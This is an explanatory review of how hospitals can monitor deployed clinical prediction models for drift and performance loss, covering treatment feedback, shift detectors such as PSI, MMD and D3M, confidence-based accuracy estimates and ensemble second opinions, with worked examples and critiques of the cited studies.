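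Withholding alerts is easiest to justify ethically while nobody knows whether the model helps, as in the Copenhagen trial. It is much harder to justify once the alerts have been shown to save lives, especially when patients are too ill to consent. But a model that helped in the past may not help now. If it has drifted, its alerts may draw staff towards the wrong patients, and patients whose alerts are withheld could be better off. Balcarcel and colleagues criticise the implicit assumption, in the rush to install models, that doing so carries no risk.

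Randomising whole units or hospitals avoids giving neighbouring patients different care, but such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A hospital could also pause the response to alerts for everyone, but *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) points out that the staff who normally respond would then need other work.

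Chen, Sjoding and Wiens propose a way to get more information from each trial. Researchers normally measure a model's performance only in the untreated group. The proposed method also uses the treated group, weighting its patients to resemble those who would or would not have had the outcome without treatment. It calculates one set of weights from the risks seen in the untreated group and another from the estimated effect of treatment, then averages the two results. In tests on synthetic data and real infection records, this was better at identifying the stronger of two models than using the untreated group alone. A hospital might therefore be able to withhold treatment from fewer patients, but it would still have to withhold it from some.

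*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes comparing patients close to the treatment threshold. A patient with a 12% predicted risk might receive treatment while the threshold is 10%, but not after it rises to 15%. The threshold itself creates the differences in care, so nobody has to hide an output at random. However, the comparison is most informative about borderline patients and provides little information about those at highest risk, for whom a missed warning matters most.

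### Surrogate outcomes and records of treatment

Ansari and colleagues explain why tracking patient outcomes, such as deaths, is an unreliable alternative for measuring how well the model works. Deaths may stay the same because clinicians ignore accurate alerts or have no effective treatment, and they may fall because of the season or a change in care unrelated to the model.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) suggests another surrogate, an earlier outcome. For example, a model that predicts 30-day survival could be checked against survival at five days. This assumes that performance on the two outcomes changes together. Using the earlier outcome shortens the label delay but does not remove treatment feedback, because antibiotics given in the first hour can also affect five-day survival.

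Recording what clinicians did after each alert makes the model's measured accuracy easier to interpret. Balcarcel and colleagues note that a fall in measured accuracy could be a sign of success if clinicians usually followed the model's recommendations. But the records do not show whether staff would have given the same treatment without the alert, and keeping them adds work in a busy department.

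In 2019, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh proposed including treatment as a model input. According to Ansari and colleagues, this works only if treated and untreated patients with the same other inputs are otherwise comparable. They rarely are, because clinicians tend to treat the patients who look sicker. The model can then learn that treatment signals danger and assign a higher risk to the patients whom treatment is protecting.

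### Estimating the untreated outcome

The remaining methods use statistics to estimate what would have happened without treatment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues monitor only the patients who received no extra treatment. These patients tend to have low predicted risks, so their overall event rate is misleading. The method therefore compares patients with the same predicted risk, using a CUSUM chart to look for changes in calibration.

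Monitoring the model only on untreated patients is valid under either of two assumptions. One is that, among patients with the same prediction and other recorded details, the choice of treatment is unrelated to what would have happened without it. The other is that any bias from that choice stays constant over time. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 40% really have that risk, but doctors treat those who look worst, so only 30% of the untreated patients deteriorate. If the true risk rises to 50% and the untreated rate to 40%, both untreated rates are too low, but the ten-point rise is correct. The second assumption fails if doctors change whom they treat, for instance because they have begun to suspect the model.

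Trust in the model can also delay detection of a shift. In one simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the shift mainly affected high-risk patients. Detection took much longer because very few of those patients remained untreated. When the shift also affected low-risk patients, trust made little difference. In an emergency, staff would ideally treat every high-risk patient, which would leave this method with no data on them.

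Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared six monitoring designs in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023). They simulated a model that predicts unplanned readmission to hospital, with an early follow-up appointment as the treatment. Three designs let clinicians decide who got an appointment, and the other three partly randomised the decision. Randomisation sped up detection when the risk changed among patients with an appointment. It slowed detection when the risk changed among patients without one, because it placed fewer patients in that group.

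The most sensitive designs searched for any group of patients whose predicted risks were too extreme, and they worked about as well without randomisation. This suggests that monitoring doesn't have to involve withholding care. However, the version without randomisation assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. It can also raise an alarm about a small group for whom the model was never well calibrated.

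Ansari and colleagues object that Feng's methods indicate whether performance has changed, but not by how much. Their own method corrects the measured figures:

true precision = recorded precision + (events prevented per patient ÷ share of patients flagged).

In the first example, alerts flagged 10% of 1,000 patients and prevented 20 events, so the observed precision of 20% corresponds to a true precision of 20% + (0.02 ÷ 0.10) = 40%. In practice, a hospital has to estimate the number of prevented events. If treatment lowers a patient's risk by 20 percentage points, and the share of patients treated rises from 5% to 15% after launch, the model has prevented 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 events per patient. Overestimating the effect of treatment by five percentage points would raise the corrected precision to 45%.

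The corrected figures closely matched the true ones in a simulation of a million patients, but the method has limits that matter in emergency care. It allows only one prediction per patient, which rules out models that keep updating their scores, such as Epic's. It also assumes that the model affects care only through alerts, but a triage tool like the one Taylor and colleagues studied can also slow care by recommending a low-urgency level. Finally, the method does not correct for patients whom staff rescue without an alert. In the earlier example of hidden decline, it would estimate sensitivity at 75%, although the model now catches only 60% of the patients who would deteriorate untreated.

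Shen proposes using expert judgement when no comparable untreated patients exist. Independent specialists reviewed the cardiac arrest patients with unknowable outcomes and estimated what would have happened if treatment had continued. Shen evaluates models separately on known outcomes and on these estimates, so that the estimates are not mistaken for facts. This avoids withholding care from anyone, but it takes specialists' time, and they may share the pessimism of the doctors who stopped treatment.

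## What can be detected from incoming data before outcomes are known?

A model's inputs and scores are available within minutes, so a hospital can monitor them almost in real time. Outcomes arrive late and treatment can distort them, but treatment given in response to a score cannot change that score. This label-free monitoring of inputs and scores can detect a change in the data, but it cannot show on its own that the predictions have become worse.

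### Missing fields, wrong units and broken feeds

The simplest checks look for faulty data rather than changes in the patient population. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* lists unexpected variables, incompatible data types and inconsistent measurements among the problems that can appear once a model is in use.

Software can count how often each field is empty. Suppose an emergency department sees 200 patients a day, and nurses normally leave the blood pressure blank for about six of them. Twenty blanks in one day would almost never happen by chance, so if a broken connection to the monitors caused that many, the problem would be obvious by evening.

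Wrong units are harder to catch. A normal lactate, a blood test used in sepsis, is about 1 in millimoles per litre and about 9 in milligrams per decilitre. If a laboratory switched from the first unit to the second without warning, a check for impossible values might miss it, because 9 millimoles per litre is dangerous but possible. The error would show in the day's median, which would jump ninefold.

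A feed can also stop. In Copenhagen, outages left a quarter of emergency calls without a score from the cardiac arrest model. Comparing the number of scores with the number of calls would have revealed the gap without any outcome data.

Images need another approach because a single pixel has no normal range. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, converted each chest X-ray into a list of numbers summarising its content, then measured its distance from the average X-ray. Few images were outliers, and most of those had quality problems that staff could correct. The study replayed past X-rays from two NHS trusts. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. The results for inputs and scores cover only one trust, because the platform kept raw monitoring data for just 30 days and the team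 extracted the second trust's data too late.

These checks help staff find the cause of a problem. If an alarm goes off because blood pressures are blank, staff know which cable or interface to look at, whereas most of the statistical tests below show only that something is different.

### Comparing one variable at a time

A field can be complete and in the right units but come from a different mix of patients. The population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check credit scores, measures how much one variable has changed. Staff divide the variable into bins and compare each bin's old share of patients, p, with its new share, q:

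PSI = sum over all bins of (q − p) × ln(q ÷ p).

Suppose the patients in the hypothetical department become older.

| Age | Old share (p) | New share (q) | q − p | ln(q ÷ p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.0223 |
| 40 to 69 | 30% | 28% | −0.02 | −0.069 | 0.0014 |
| 70 and over | 20% | 32% | +0.12 | +0.470 | 0.0564 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.0801 |

The two factors in each row always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data quality measures for medical AI, notes that the index is a symmetrised form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Swapping the old and new periods therefore does not change the result.

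The number of patients aged 70 and over has risen from 40 to 64 a day, which the department would certainly notice. Yet the PSI is below 0.1, which by the usual rule of thumb means no substantial change. The upper threshold, above which a change counts as significant, is 0.2 in *Metric Hub* and 0.25 in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023).

Fixed thresholds also don't account for the number of patients and bins, a criticism that the 2023 review takes from earlier statistical work. If staff divided 50 patients among ten equal bins and compared them with a very large set of old records, chance would push the PSI above 0.25 roughly one time in five. With three bins and a week's 1,400 patients, chance would push it above about 0.004 only one time in 20. The index of 0.08 in the example is therefore far larger than chance would plausibly produce,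 although it counts as negligible under the rule of thumb.

The index is still useful for ranking variables by how much their distributions have changed. In the Perth admission data, Williams and colleagues found values below 0.01 for heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, but mostly above 0.25 for the presenting complaint.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. For every possible value x, it compares the share of old patients at or below x with the share of new patients at or below x, and takes the largest gap:

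D = maximum over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|.

In the example, the share of patients under 70 fell from 80% to 68%, so D is at least 0.12. If the department compared 200 old patients with 200 new ones, D would have to exceed about 0.136 to be significant at the 5% level, so a gap of 0.12 would not be significant. With 1,400 patients in each group, the threshold falls to about 0.05, and the same gap would be clearly significant.

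A model with 50 inputs needs 50 such tests. Running that many tests makes false alarms more likely, and so does monitoring many patient groups. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so a change in any one variable has to be significant at the 0.1% level.

Tests that check each variable separately miss changes in how variables combine. Suppose low blood pressure used to occur mainly in older patients and now occurs mainly in younger ones. The share of older patients and the share of patients with low blood pressure could both stay the same, so neither test would detect the change.

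### Comparing whole patients

One way to compare all the variables together is to train a second model, a domain classifier, to tell earlier patients from new ones. It does not predict anything about their health. If the two groups are alike, the classifier does no better than chance.

For example, staff could take 1,000 old and 1,000 new patients, train a classifier to tell them apart using half of each group, and test it on the other half. Guessing would get about 500 of the 1,000 test patients right and would be unlikely to get more than about 530. In Perth, such a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.701 at telling 2016–2017 visits from later ones. Staff can also check the patients the classifier most confidently labels as new for clues to what has changed.

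Another method, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), asks whether patients resemble others from their own period more than they resemble patients from the other period. It first needs a measure of similarity, commonly

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² ÷ σ),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two patients' inputs and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Identical patients score 1, and very different ones score close to 0. Then

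MMD² = average k among old pairs + average k among new pairs − 2 × average k between old and new.

If the average similarity is 0.60 among old patients, 0.58 among new ones and 0.50 between the groups, the result is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If both groups came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero. To check whether 0.18 could be due to chance, software shuffles the "old" and "new" tags many times and recalculates the result each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 0.18 or more, the test raises an alarm.

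In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods on two collections of small images. They altered the data, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing part of one category, and recorded how often each method detected the change. They ran MMD on at most 1,000 new images because it compares every pair of images, which becomes slow as the number of images grows.

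| Share of simulated shifts detected | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, one at a time | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw inputs, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Model outputs, one at a time | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Model outputs, MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | – |

The domain classifier did badly with few images, presumably because half of them had to be used for training, which left only the other half for testing. The separate tests performed about as well as MMD despite the Bonferroni correction, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues. The best results came from testing the model's outputs instead of its inputs.

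### Why the model's outputs are often easier to test

A triage model may take hundreds of inputs but return only one probability. Tests for shift lose power as the number of variables grows, because random variation in the rest hides a real change in a few. Shift can therefore be easier to detect in the model's scores, which depend mainly on the inputs relevant to the outcome. A change in the order of patients' surnames, for example, would alter the raw data without affecting the scores.

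*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gave this approach a mathematical basis. In its example, a pneumonia model is trained in August on X-rays of which 0.1% show pneumonia. In January, the model predicts pneumonia in 5% of the week's patients. The model is the same, so the patients must have changed. The size of the change can be estimated if X-rays of patients with pneumonia, and of patients without it, look the same as they did in August.

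The assumption is label shift, under which the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If Q is the new share of critical patients,

share with an alert = sensitivity × Q + (1 − specificity) × (1 − Q).

In the hypothetical department, sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity 0.85, so 18.75% of patients normally set off an alert. If that share rises to 22.5% over a week, solving 0.225 = 0.90Q + 0.15(1 − Q) gives Q = 10%, where Q is the proportion of patients who are critical. This is twice the usual proportion. With 1,400 patients, the margin of error on Q is about three percentage points either way. The department can make this estimate at the end of the week, without waiting for outcomes.

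Lipton and colleagues call the method black box shift estimation because it needs only the model's outputs and its past error rates. The model doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, but its alerts must be more common in one outcome group than in the other. A better model makes the test more sensitive. The test detected label shift in images of handwritten digits almost as well as a test that used the true labels.

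The estimate can be badly wrong if the change is not label shift. For example, a new laboratory test that inflated the scores could also raise alerts to 22.5%, and the formula would still give 10%. The method depends less on the label-shift assumption when it is used only to detect change. Rabanser and colleagues found that it worked well for many kinds of shift that violated the assumption.

Testing only the outputs misses some shifts, which is a reason to monitor some important inputs as well. For example, if frail older patients replaced younger ones with similar scores, the distribution of scores would stay the same, although the model might be much less reliable for the new patients.

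A CUSUM chart also works well for scores. In their X-ray study, Luis and colleagues used one for each finding to add up evidence about how often the software reported it, rather than about errors. They first estimated how often to expect the finding given each patient's age and sex, so that an older group of patients would not by itself set off an alarm. They then used the chart to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. At the trust with usable data, most findings from both commercial products stayed stable.

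### Fourteen-day windows at seven Toronto hospitals

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of this approach on patient records. It uses the records of 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of five academic and two community hospitals in Toronto, from January 2010 to August 2020. The model predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks, first at 24 hours after admission and then every day. Its 91 inputs come from laboratory tests, transfusions, imaging reports and administrative records. Because these patients were already on a ward, the results apply more directly to deterioration warnings than to triage.

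The Toronto team first tried several detectors on artificial changes, such as added noise and swapped inputs. MMD applied to the model's outputs worked best. Rabanser and colleagues had found that outputs worked better with separate tests, so the best combination seems to depend on the data. The team then compared groups of patients that differed in a known way, and tracked some changes over time with a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time.

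| Change | Did the detector find a shift? |
|---|---|
| Younger age groups | Yes, larger the younger the patients |
| Admission from a nursing home or acute care institution | Yes |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Men compared with women | No |
| Change in the number of BNP tests at one hospital | Yes |
| Change in the number of D-dimer tests at the same hospital | Yes |
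| Upgrade to high-sensitivity troponin at two hospitals, February 2015 | No |
| COVID-19, whole period | No |
| COVID-19, 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

BNP is a blood marker of heart failure and D-dimer a marker of blood clots. For both, the shift was in how many tests staff did, so the detector was probably picking up a change in clinical practice rather than in patients' health. The choice of period also matters. In the COVID-19 rows, pooling the whole pandemic hid a shift that coincided with the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

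The detector raised no alarm after the troponin upgrade, a known cause of concept drift, but this result is harder to interpret. The model may have relied little on troponin. The main article does not report whether the model's accuracy fell at those two hospitals, so it doesn't show whether an alarm was warranted.

For the shifts it did detect, the team measured how much performance fell in each patient group. Besides the AUROC, they used the AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. The AUPRC is more informative than the AUROC when few patients die.

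| Shift | Patient group | Change in AUROC | Change in AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNP and D-dimer | Respiratory disease | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| BNP | Mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| BNP | Nervous system disease | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| D-dimer | Tumours | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| D-dimer | Circulatory disease | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| D-dimer | Digestive disease | −0.16 | −0.21 |
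| Community to academic hospital | Aged 65 and over | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Community to academic hospital | Younger patients | +0.07 | −0.26 |

Some of these losses are very large, but they may come from small groups of patients. The study's margins of error come from training the model five times from different random starting points, so they reflect chance variation in training but probably not in which patients fell into each group. A loss that follows a drop in BNP testing also wasn't necessarily caused by it, since other things at the hospital could have changed in the same months.

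The article also gives conflicting dates for the two changes. It first places the change in BNP tests in 2015 and the change in D-dimer tests in 2018, but later says that the window from March 2015 to July 2016 covered the fall in D-dimer tests and the window from September 2017 to January 2019 covered the fall in BNP tests. The main text does not resolve the conflict, though the supplementary charts of those windows might. Without knowing the order, readers cannot tell from these two examples how quickly the detector responded to either change.

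Subasri and colleagues also used the detector to decide when to update the model, in a simulation covering March 2019 to August 2020. Updating after a detected shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best settings were 1,000 encounters per test, a p-value threshold of 0.01, updates 120 days apart and training on the latest 60 days of data. Training on longer periods made the model overfit or lose what it had learned earlier. Updating the model requires outcomes, even though detecting a shift does not, and the team chose 60 days partly to allow for label delay. They seem to have chosen the settings using the same months in which they measured the benefit, which would make the benefit look larger than it is.

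The reported benefit of updating the model is hard to reconcile with the study's other results. During the pandemic, the updated model's AUROC was reportedly 0.44 higher than that of a model left unchanged. Since an AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Yet the model's AUROC in the diagnostic groups the article describes was between 0.75 and 0.87 on patients from 2019 and 2020, and the detector found no shift over the pandemic as a whole. Another improvement in the study, training on all seven hospitals together, raised the AUROC by only 0.04. A misplaced decimal point would explain the discrepancy, but that is a guess, so it is safest to conclude only that updating helped by an unknown amount.

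A single hospital would also struggle to copy the design. The study included 143,049 patients, an average of about 510 a fortnight for the seven hospitals combined. Encounters outnumbered patients because some patients had more than one stay, but one hospital might still need months to collect 1,000 encounters.

### Chest X-rays and the size of the sample

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined how sample size affects drift detection. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, near Toronto, and a model trained to identify 14 findings. It tested three detectors that used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). One compared summaries of the images, another compared the model's outputs, and the third combined the two.

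To simulate population changes, the researchers replaced part of the new sample with extra patients from one group. When they added men to samples of 4,000 X-rays, the combined detector did not raise an alarm until the extra men made up 40% of the sample. With samples of 500, it raised no alarm even at 50%. Collecting 4,000 X-rays can take a small radiology department months.

Sensitivity also varied between groups, and the researchers could not explain why. An extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took an extra 30% of patients aged 65 and over. An emergency service needs the opposite, because older patients are more likely to be critically ill. A hospital that relied on such a detector could be slower to notice patients arriving from a new care home than an influx of students.

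COVID-19 was a much bigger change, and samples of 500 were enough to detect it. Kore and colleagues compared X-rays from one 30-day period with those from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between them, and widened the periods when too few patients came in. The combined detector raised an alarm at the first wave and another when the wave ended, both with a delay. The second alarm is expected because the comparison period also moved forward and by then covered the wave. The same design could miss a slow drift, in which each month differs little from the one before. A fixed comparison period would catch that drift but would also raise an alarm every winter.

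The model's average AUROC across findings hardly changed throughout the first wave. It was also stable in most of the artificial shifts, and average performance measures changed by less than 3% in the example the researchers examined most closely. Results for individual findings changed more but were noisy. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift.

That is true, but hospitals mostly care about performance, and if performance really was stable, the drift did little harm. Their stronger argument is that measured performance may be wrong. Software extracted this study's labels from radiologists' reports, and such software can become less accurate when patients or reports change.

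Hand-checked samples can also give the wrong error rate when they no longer match the patients, as Kore and colleagues illustrate. Suppose a model errs in 8% of men and 20% of women, and staff check 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once the patient mix. They find an error rate of 9.2%. If the mix reverses, the true rate becomes 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2%. A test on the inputs would detect the new mix, so staff would know to change their sample.

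### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

With enough data, a significance test will detect differences too small to matter in practice. If a health system compared 100,000 earlier patients with 100,000 new ones, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would flag a gap of about 0.6 percentage points between their cumulative distributions. *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* describes this problem in population studies and instead uses the population stability index (PSI), which measures the size of a difference rather than the strength of the evidence for it.

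Rabanser and colleagues detected a difference between the training and test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, although the two groups are supposed to be interchangeable. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The odds against this difference arising by chance are billions to one, but it does not harm a model's ability to read the digits.

Detectors can raise alarms on harmless shifts even when samples are small. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested 15 existing detectors on batches of 128 cases. They classed a shift as benign if the model's accuracy fell by no more than 4.8 percentage points. On five of the seven benign shifts, MMD raised an alarm in every batch. In one of the five, which involved readmissions of patients with diabetes, the model had become 2.3 points more accurate. Testing the model's outputs did better but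 still raised an alarm in 60% of the batches. MMD's high detection rate on harmful shifts is less impressive because it also raised alarms on most benign ones.

Nguyen and colleagues explain that no test on the inputs can track harm perfectly, because accuracy falls only when more patients are of the kinds the model gets wrong, while such a test responds to any change in the mix of patients. Their own detector, which uses disagreement between versions of a model, also raised false alarms on the diabetes data.

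Concept drift causes the opposite error. If the mix of patients stays the same, so do the inputs and the model's scores. A test on either will then raise an alarm only as often as it would by chance, however many patients it includes. In the earlier example of a bed forecast that became 13 beds too high, the mix of patients and their predicted risks stayed the same, so the PSI would have been zero.

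## How can a harmful shift be told from a harmless one without outcomes?

Tests on inputs and scores measure how much the data have changed, but a hospital mostly wants to know whether its model now makes more mistakes. Several methods try to estimate this without waiting for outcomes by using indirect signs of error, such as disagreement between similar models or clinicians rejecting the output. Each depends on an assumption that links the sign to real errors.

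### Disagreement between versions of one model

Many slightly different models can fit the same training records about equally well. Their predictions tend to match for the kinds of patient common in those records, but can differ widely for unfamiliar ones. If their predictions differ more than usual for this week's patients, the hospital's model is probably making more errors.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor called D3M that is built on this idea. Developers first train the model so that its last layer has a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. The model predicts by averaging over that range, and each setting drawn from it gives another version of the model.

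Next, they record how much disagreement is normal. Software takes a random batch of familiar patients who were not in the training data and draws 5,000 versions of the model. It calculates the share of patients for whom each version's answer differs from the main model's, and keeps only the highest share. It does this for 1,000 batches and stores the results.

Once the model is in use, the monitor calculates the same figure for each batch of new patients and raises an alarm if the figure exceeds a high quantile of the stored results. For example, if 95% of the stored results are below 12%, the monitor raises an alarm when one version disagrees with the main model about 30 of 200 new patients, or 15%. The monitor doesn't need the training records at this stage, which helps with privacy.

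The versions agreed too often to be useful, so the software draws each version's answer at random according to its probabilities. A version that gives a patient a 40% risk of dying will predict death four times in ten. Much of the measured disagreement can therefore come from patients with middling risks, even if every version gives them the same risk.

The most relevant test used records of more than 200,000 general medicine patients at seven hospitals. The model predicted death within 14 days, and the monitor checked batches of 200 patients. After training on older records, the model lost little or no performance in any half-year from 2018 to 2021, although the death rate rose from 3.5% to 4.5% in early 2020. Any alarm in this period was therefore false. D3M, which was set to allow false alarms on 5% of batches, raised few of them and did well compared with the other methods. Even a 5%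 rate would be a burden in the hypothetical emergency department, where checking one batch a day would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

To create a harmful shift, the team trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and gradually replaced the test patients with people over 85, who were almost ten times as likely to die. The model's performance clearly fell. D3M detected this enormous shift, but so did every other method, including ordinary tests for a change in the inputs, so the experiment doesn't show that D3M is better than simpler tests at finding harmful shifts.

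D3M was less reliable with small batches. In one test, a heart disease model trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary performed worse on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. With batches of 50 patients, D3M detected the shift 69% of the time on average, compared with 98% for a domain classifier, which only checks whether the patient population has changed. With batches of 200, D3M's detection rate rose to 99%.

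The 69% is an average over repeated runs of the same procedure, and results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, so two hospitals could set up D3M in the same way and get monitors of very different quality. The average includes only runs in which D3M raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of familiar batches. A hospital could run the same check before launch, but might have to set up the monitor several times before one passed.

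D3M's mathematical guarantee assumes that the link between inputs and outcomes has not changed, so it covers covariate shift but not concept drift. Even under covariate shift, detection can fail if the original model is poor. The predictions of its versions may then differ as much for familiar patients as for new ones, and Nguyen, Shui and colleagues prove that in that case the chance of detecting harm is about as low as the false alarm rate.

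### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

A well-calibrated model's probabilities can be used to estimate how often it is right. If it gives patients a 90% risk and predicts critical care, it should be right about nine in ten of them. If it gives them a 30% risk and predicts no critical care, it should be right about seven in ten. Averaging these figures over a batch gives an estimate of accuracy:

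estimated accuracy = average probability that the model gives to its own answer.

Accuracy is not very informative in triage, because a model that never predicted critical care would be 95% accurate in the hypothetical department. The same approach can estimate sensitivity. Suppose that 40 of the day's 200 patients set off an alert, with an average predicted risk of 22.5%, and the other 160 have an average predicted risk of 0.625%. The first group is expected to include 9 critical patients and the second group 1, so the estimated sensitivity is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%.

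If frailer patients then arrive and the average predicted risk among those without an alert rises to 2.5%, the expected number of missed critical patients is 4. Estimated sensitivity falls to 9 ÷ 13, or 69%, which the department can calculate the same evening.

Modern neural networks are usually overconfident, so developers need to correct their probabilities before using them to estimate performance. The standard correction divides the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature, chosen so that average confidence matches accuracy on labelled cases. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that a single temperature works badly when one outcome is rare, because networks then tend to be overconfident about the common outcome and underconfident about the rare one. Their tool, MOVAL, uses a separate correction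 for each outcome. In tests on ordinary and medical images, it reduced the estimation error for real-world classification tasks by 43% compared with earlier methods. The work mainly concerns differences in how images are acquired, such as differences between scanners.

The estimate is reliable only if the model stays calibrated on the new patients. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that calibration learned on old data often fails under covariate shift. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) finds that confidence alone is not enough to estimate performance on cases far from the training data. Counting every case beyond a certain distance as an error improved the estimates, and this cautious rule might also suit patients unlike any in the old records.

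Concept drift is a more basic problem because the calculation uses only the predicted probabilities, which depend only on the inputs. If patients with the same readings become sicker, the estimate stays the same. An accuracy estimate for the Perth admission model would have had the same error as its bed forecasts, because both use the same probabilities.

### A second opinion on brain scans

D3M has to be built into the model, and MOVAL needs the model's raw scores. A hospital that buys a commercial product often gets only a yes-or-no answer from it. The Ensemble Monitoring Model, developed at Stanford University, needs only that answer and the original scan. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested it on a commercial product that detects bleeding in the brain.

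The team trained five neural networks with different designs to do the same task, using 18,370 public head CT scans. The product and all five networks process every new scan, and the monitor counts how many of the networks give the same answer as the product. The team tested this on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 45% of which showed a bleed.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
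| All five networks agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product misclassified 20% of all scans. It misclassified 8.5% of those where all five networks agreed with it and 35% of those where at least one disagreed. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of error, although the product still classified most of the scans with some disagreement correctly.

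The 138 errors that the product shared with all five networks are the most worrying. The paper's totals imply that 117 of them were missed bleeds. Many of the shared errors involved very faint bleeds or features that looked like blood. If the networks made mistakes independently, and each had an even chance of repeating each error, all five would have repeated only about 18 of the product's 592 errors. Models trained for the same task can fail on the same scans, and a new scanner could make them all fail at once.

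Fang and colleagues also compared the benefit of warnings with the work they created. The monitor flagged a positive result as low-confidence if at most two networks agreed with it, and a negative result only if none did. The comparison assumes that radiologists corrected every error the monitor flagged.

| Share of scans with a bleed | Positive results: relative gain in accuracy | Positive results: unnecessary reviews | Negative results: relative gain in accuracy | Negative results: unnecessary reviews |
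|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

At Stanford, 6.5% of scans from emergency units showed a bleed, so the last row is closest to emergency care. In that row, warnings about positive results were well worth the extra work. Warnings about negative results, which could reveal a missed bleed, increased unnecessary reviews by more than they improved accuracy.

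*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on individual scans, not on drift. The paper suggests tracking the level of agreement between the monitor's networks and the product over days or months, since a sustained change could mean that the product's performance has changed. The networks may also need updating. Performance differed by sex, age and race, so the same level of agreement may not mean the same thing for every patient.

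*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes another way to check a commercial brain-bleed tool, using a majority vote among several language models as the reference answer. This could save radiologists from labelling scans by hand, but the vote can be wrong.

### Whether clinicians accept the output

Clinicians have information that a model lacks, such as how ill a patient looks, so their reactions could reveal its errors. Luis and colleagues included these reactions in FAMOS, their chest X-ray monitoring system at two NHS trusts.

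The system used CUSUM charts to track how often each product reported each finding. The charts raised alarms for three findings from one product and one finding from the other. A rise in reported lung opacities, for example, could come from the product overreporting them or from an increase in pneumonia, and adjusting the charts for age and sex cannot separate the two. Some of the alarms may also have been due to chance, because the team ran many charts without correcting for their number.

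To track reactions to the product, four readers at each trust reviewed 180 X-rays each in ten sessions over three months. They accepted its output only if they agreed with every finding. At the first trust, where experienced radiographers worked in dedicated sessions, acceptance started at about 72% and did not rise. At the second, trainee radiologists did the reviews alongside their normal duties, and the fitted acceptance rate rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth.

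Model improvement cannot explain the rise in acceptance, because the suppliers did not update either product during the study and the X-rays came from a random sample of old ones. A hospital that saw the same rise in live use might take it as a sign that its model was improving. The readers in the study may have learned when to trust the output, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Luis and colleagues could not tell which, because they did not compare the readers' decisions with the correct answers. The trend was statistically significant across the group, but no individual reader's chart crossed its control limit, and one reader became less likely to accept the output.

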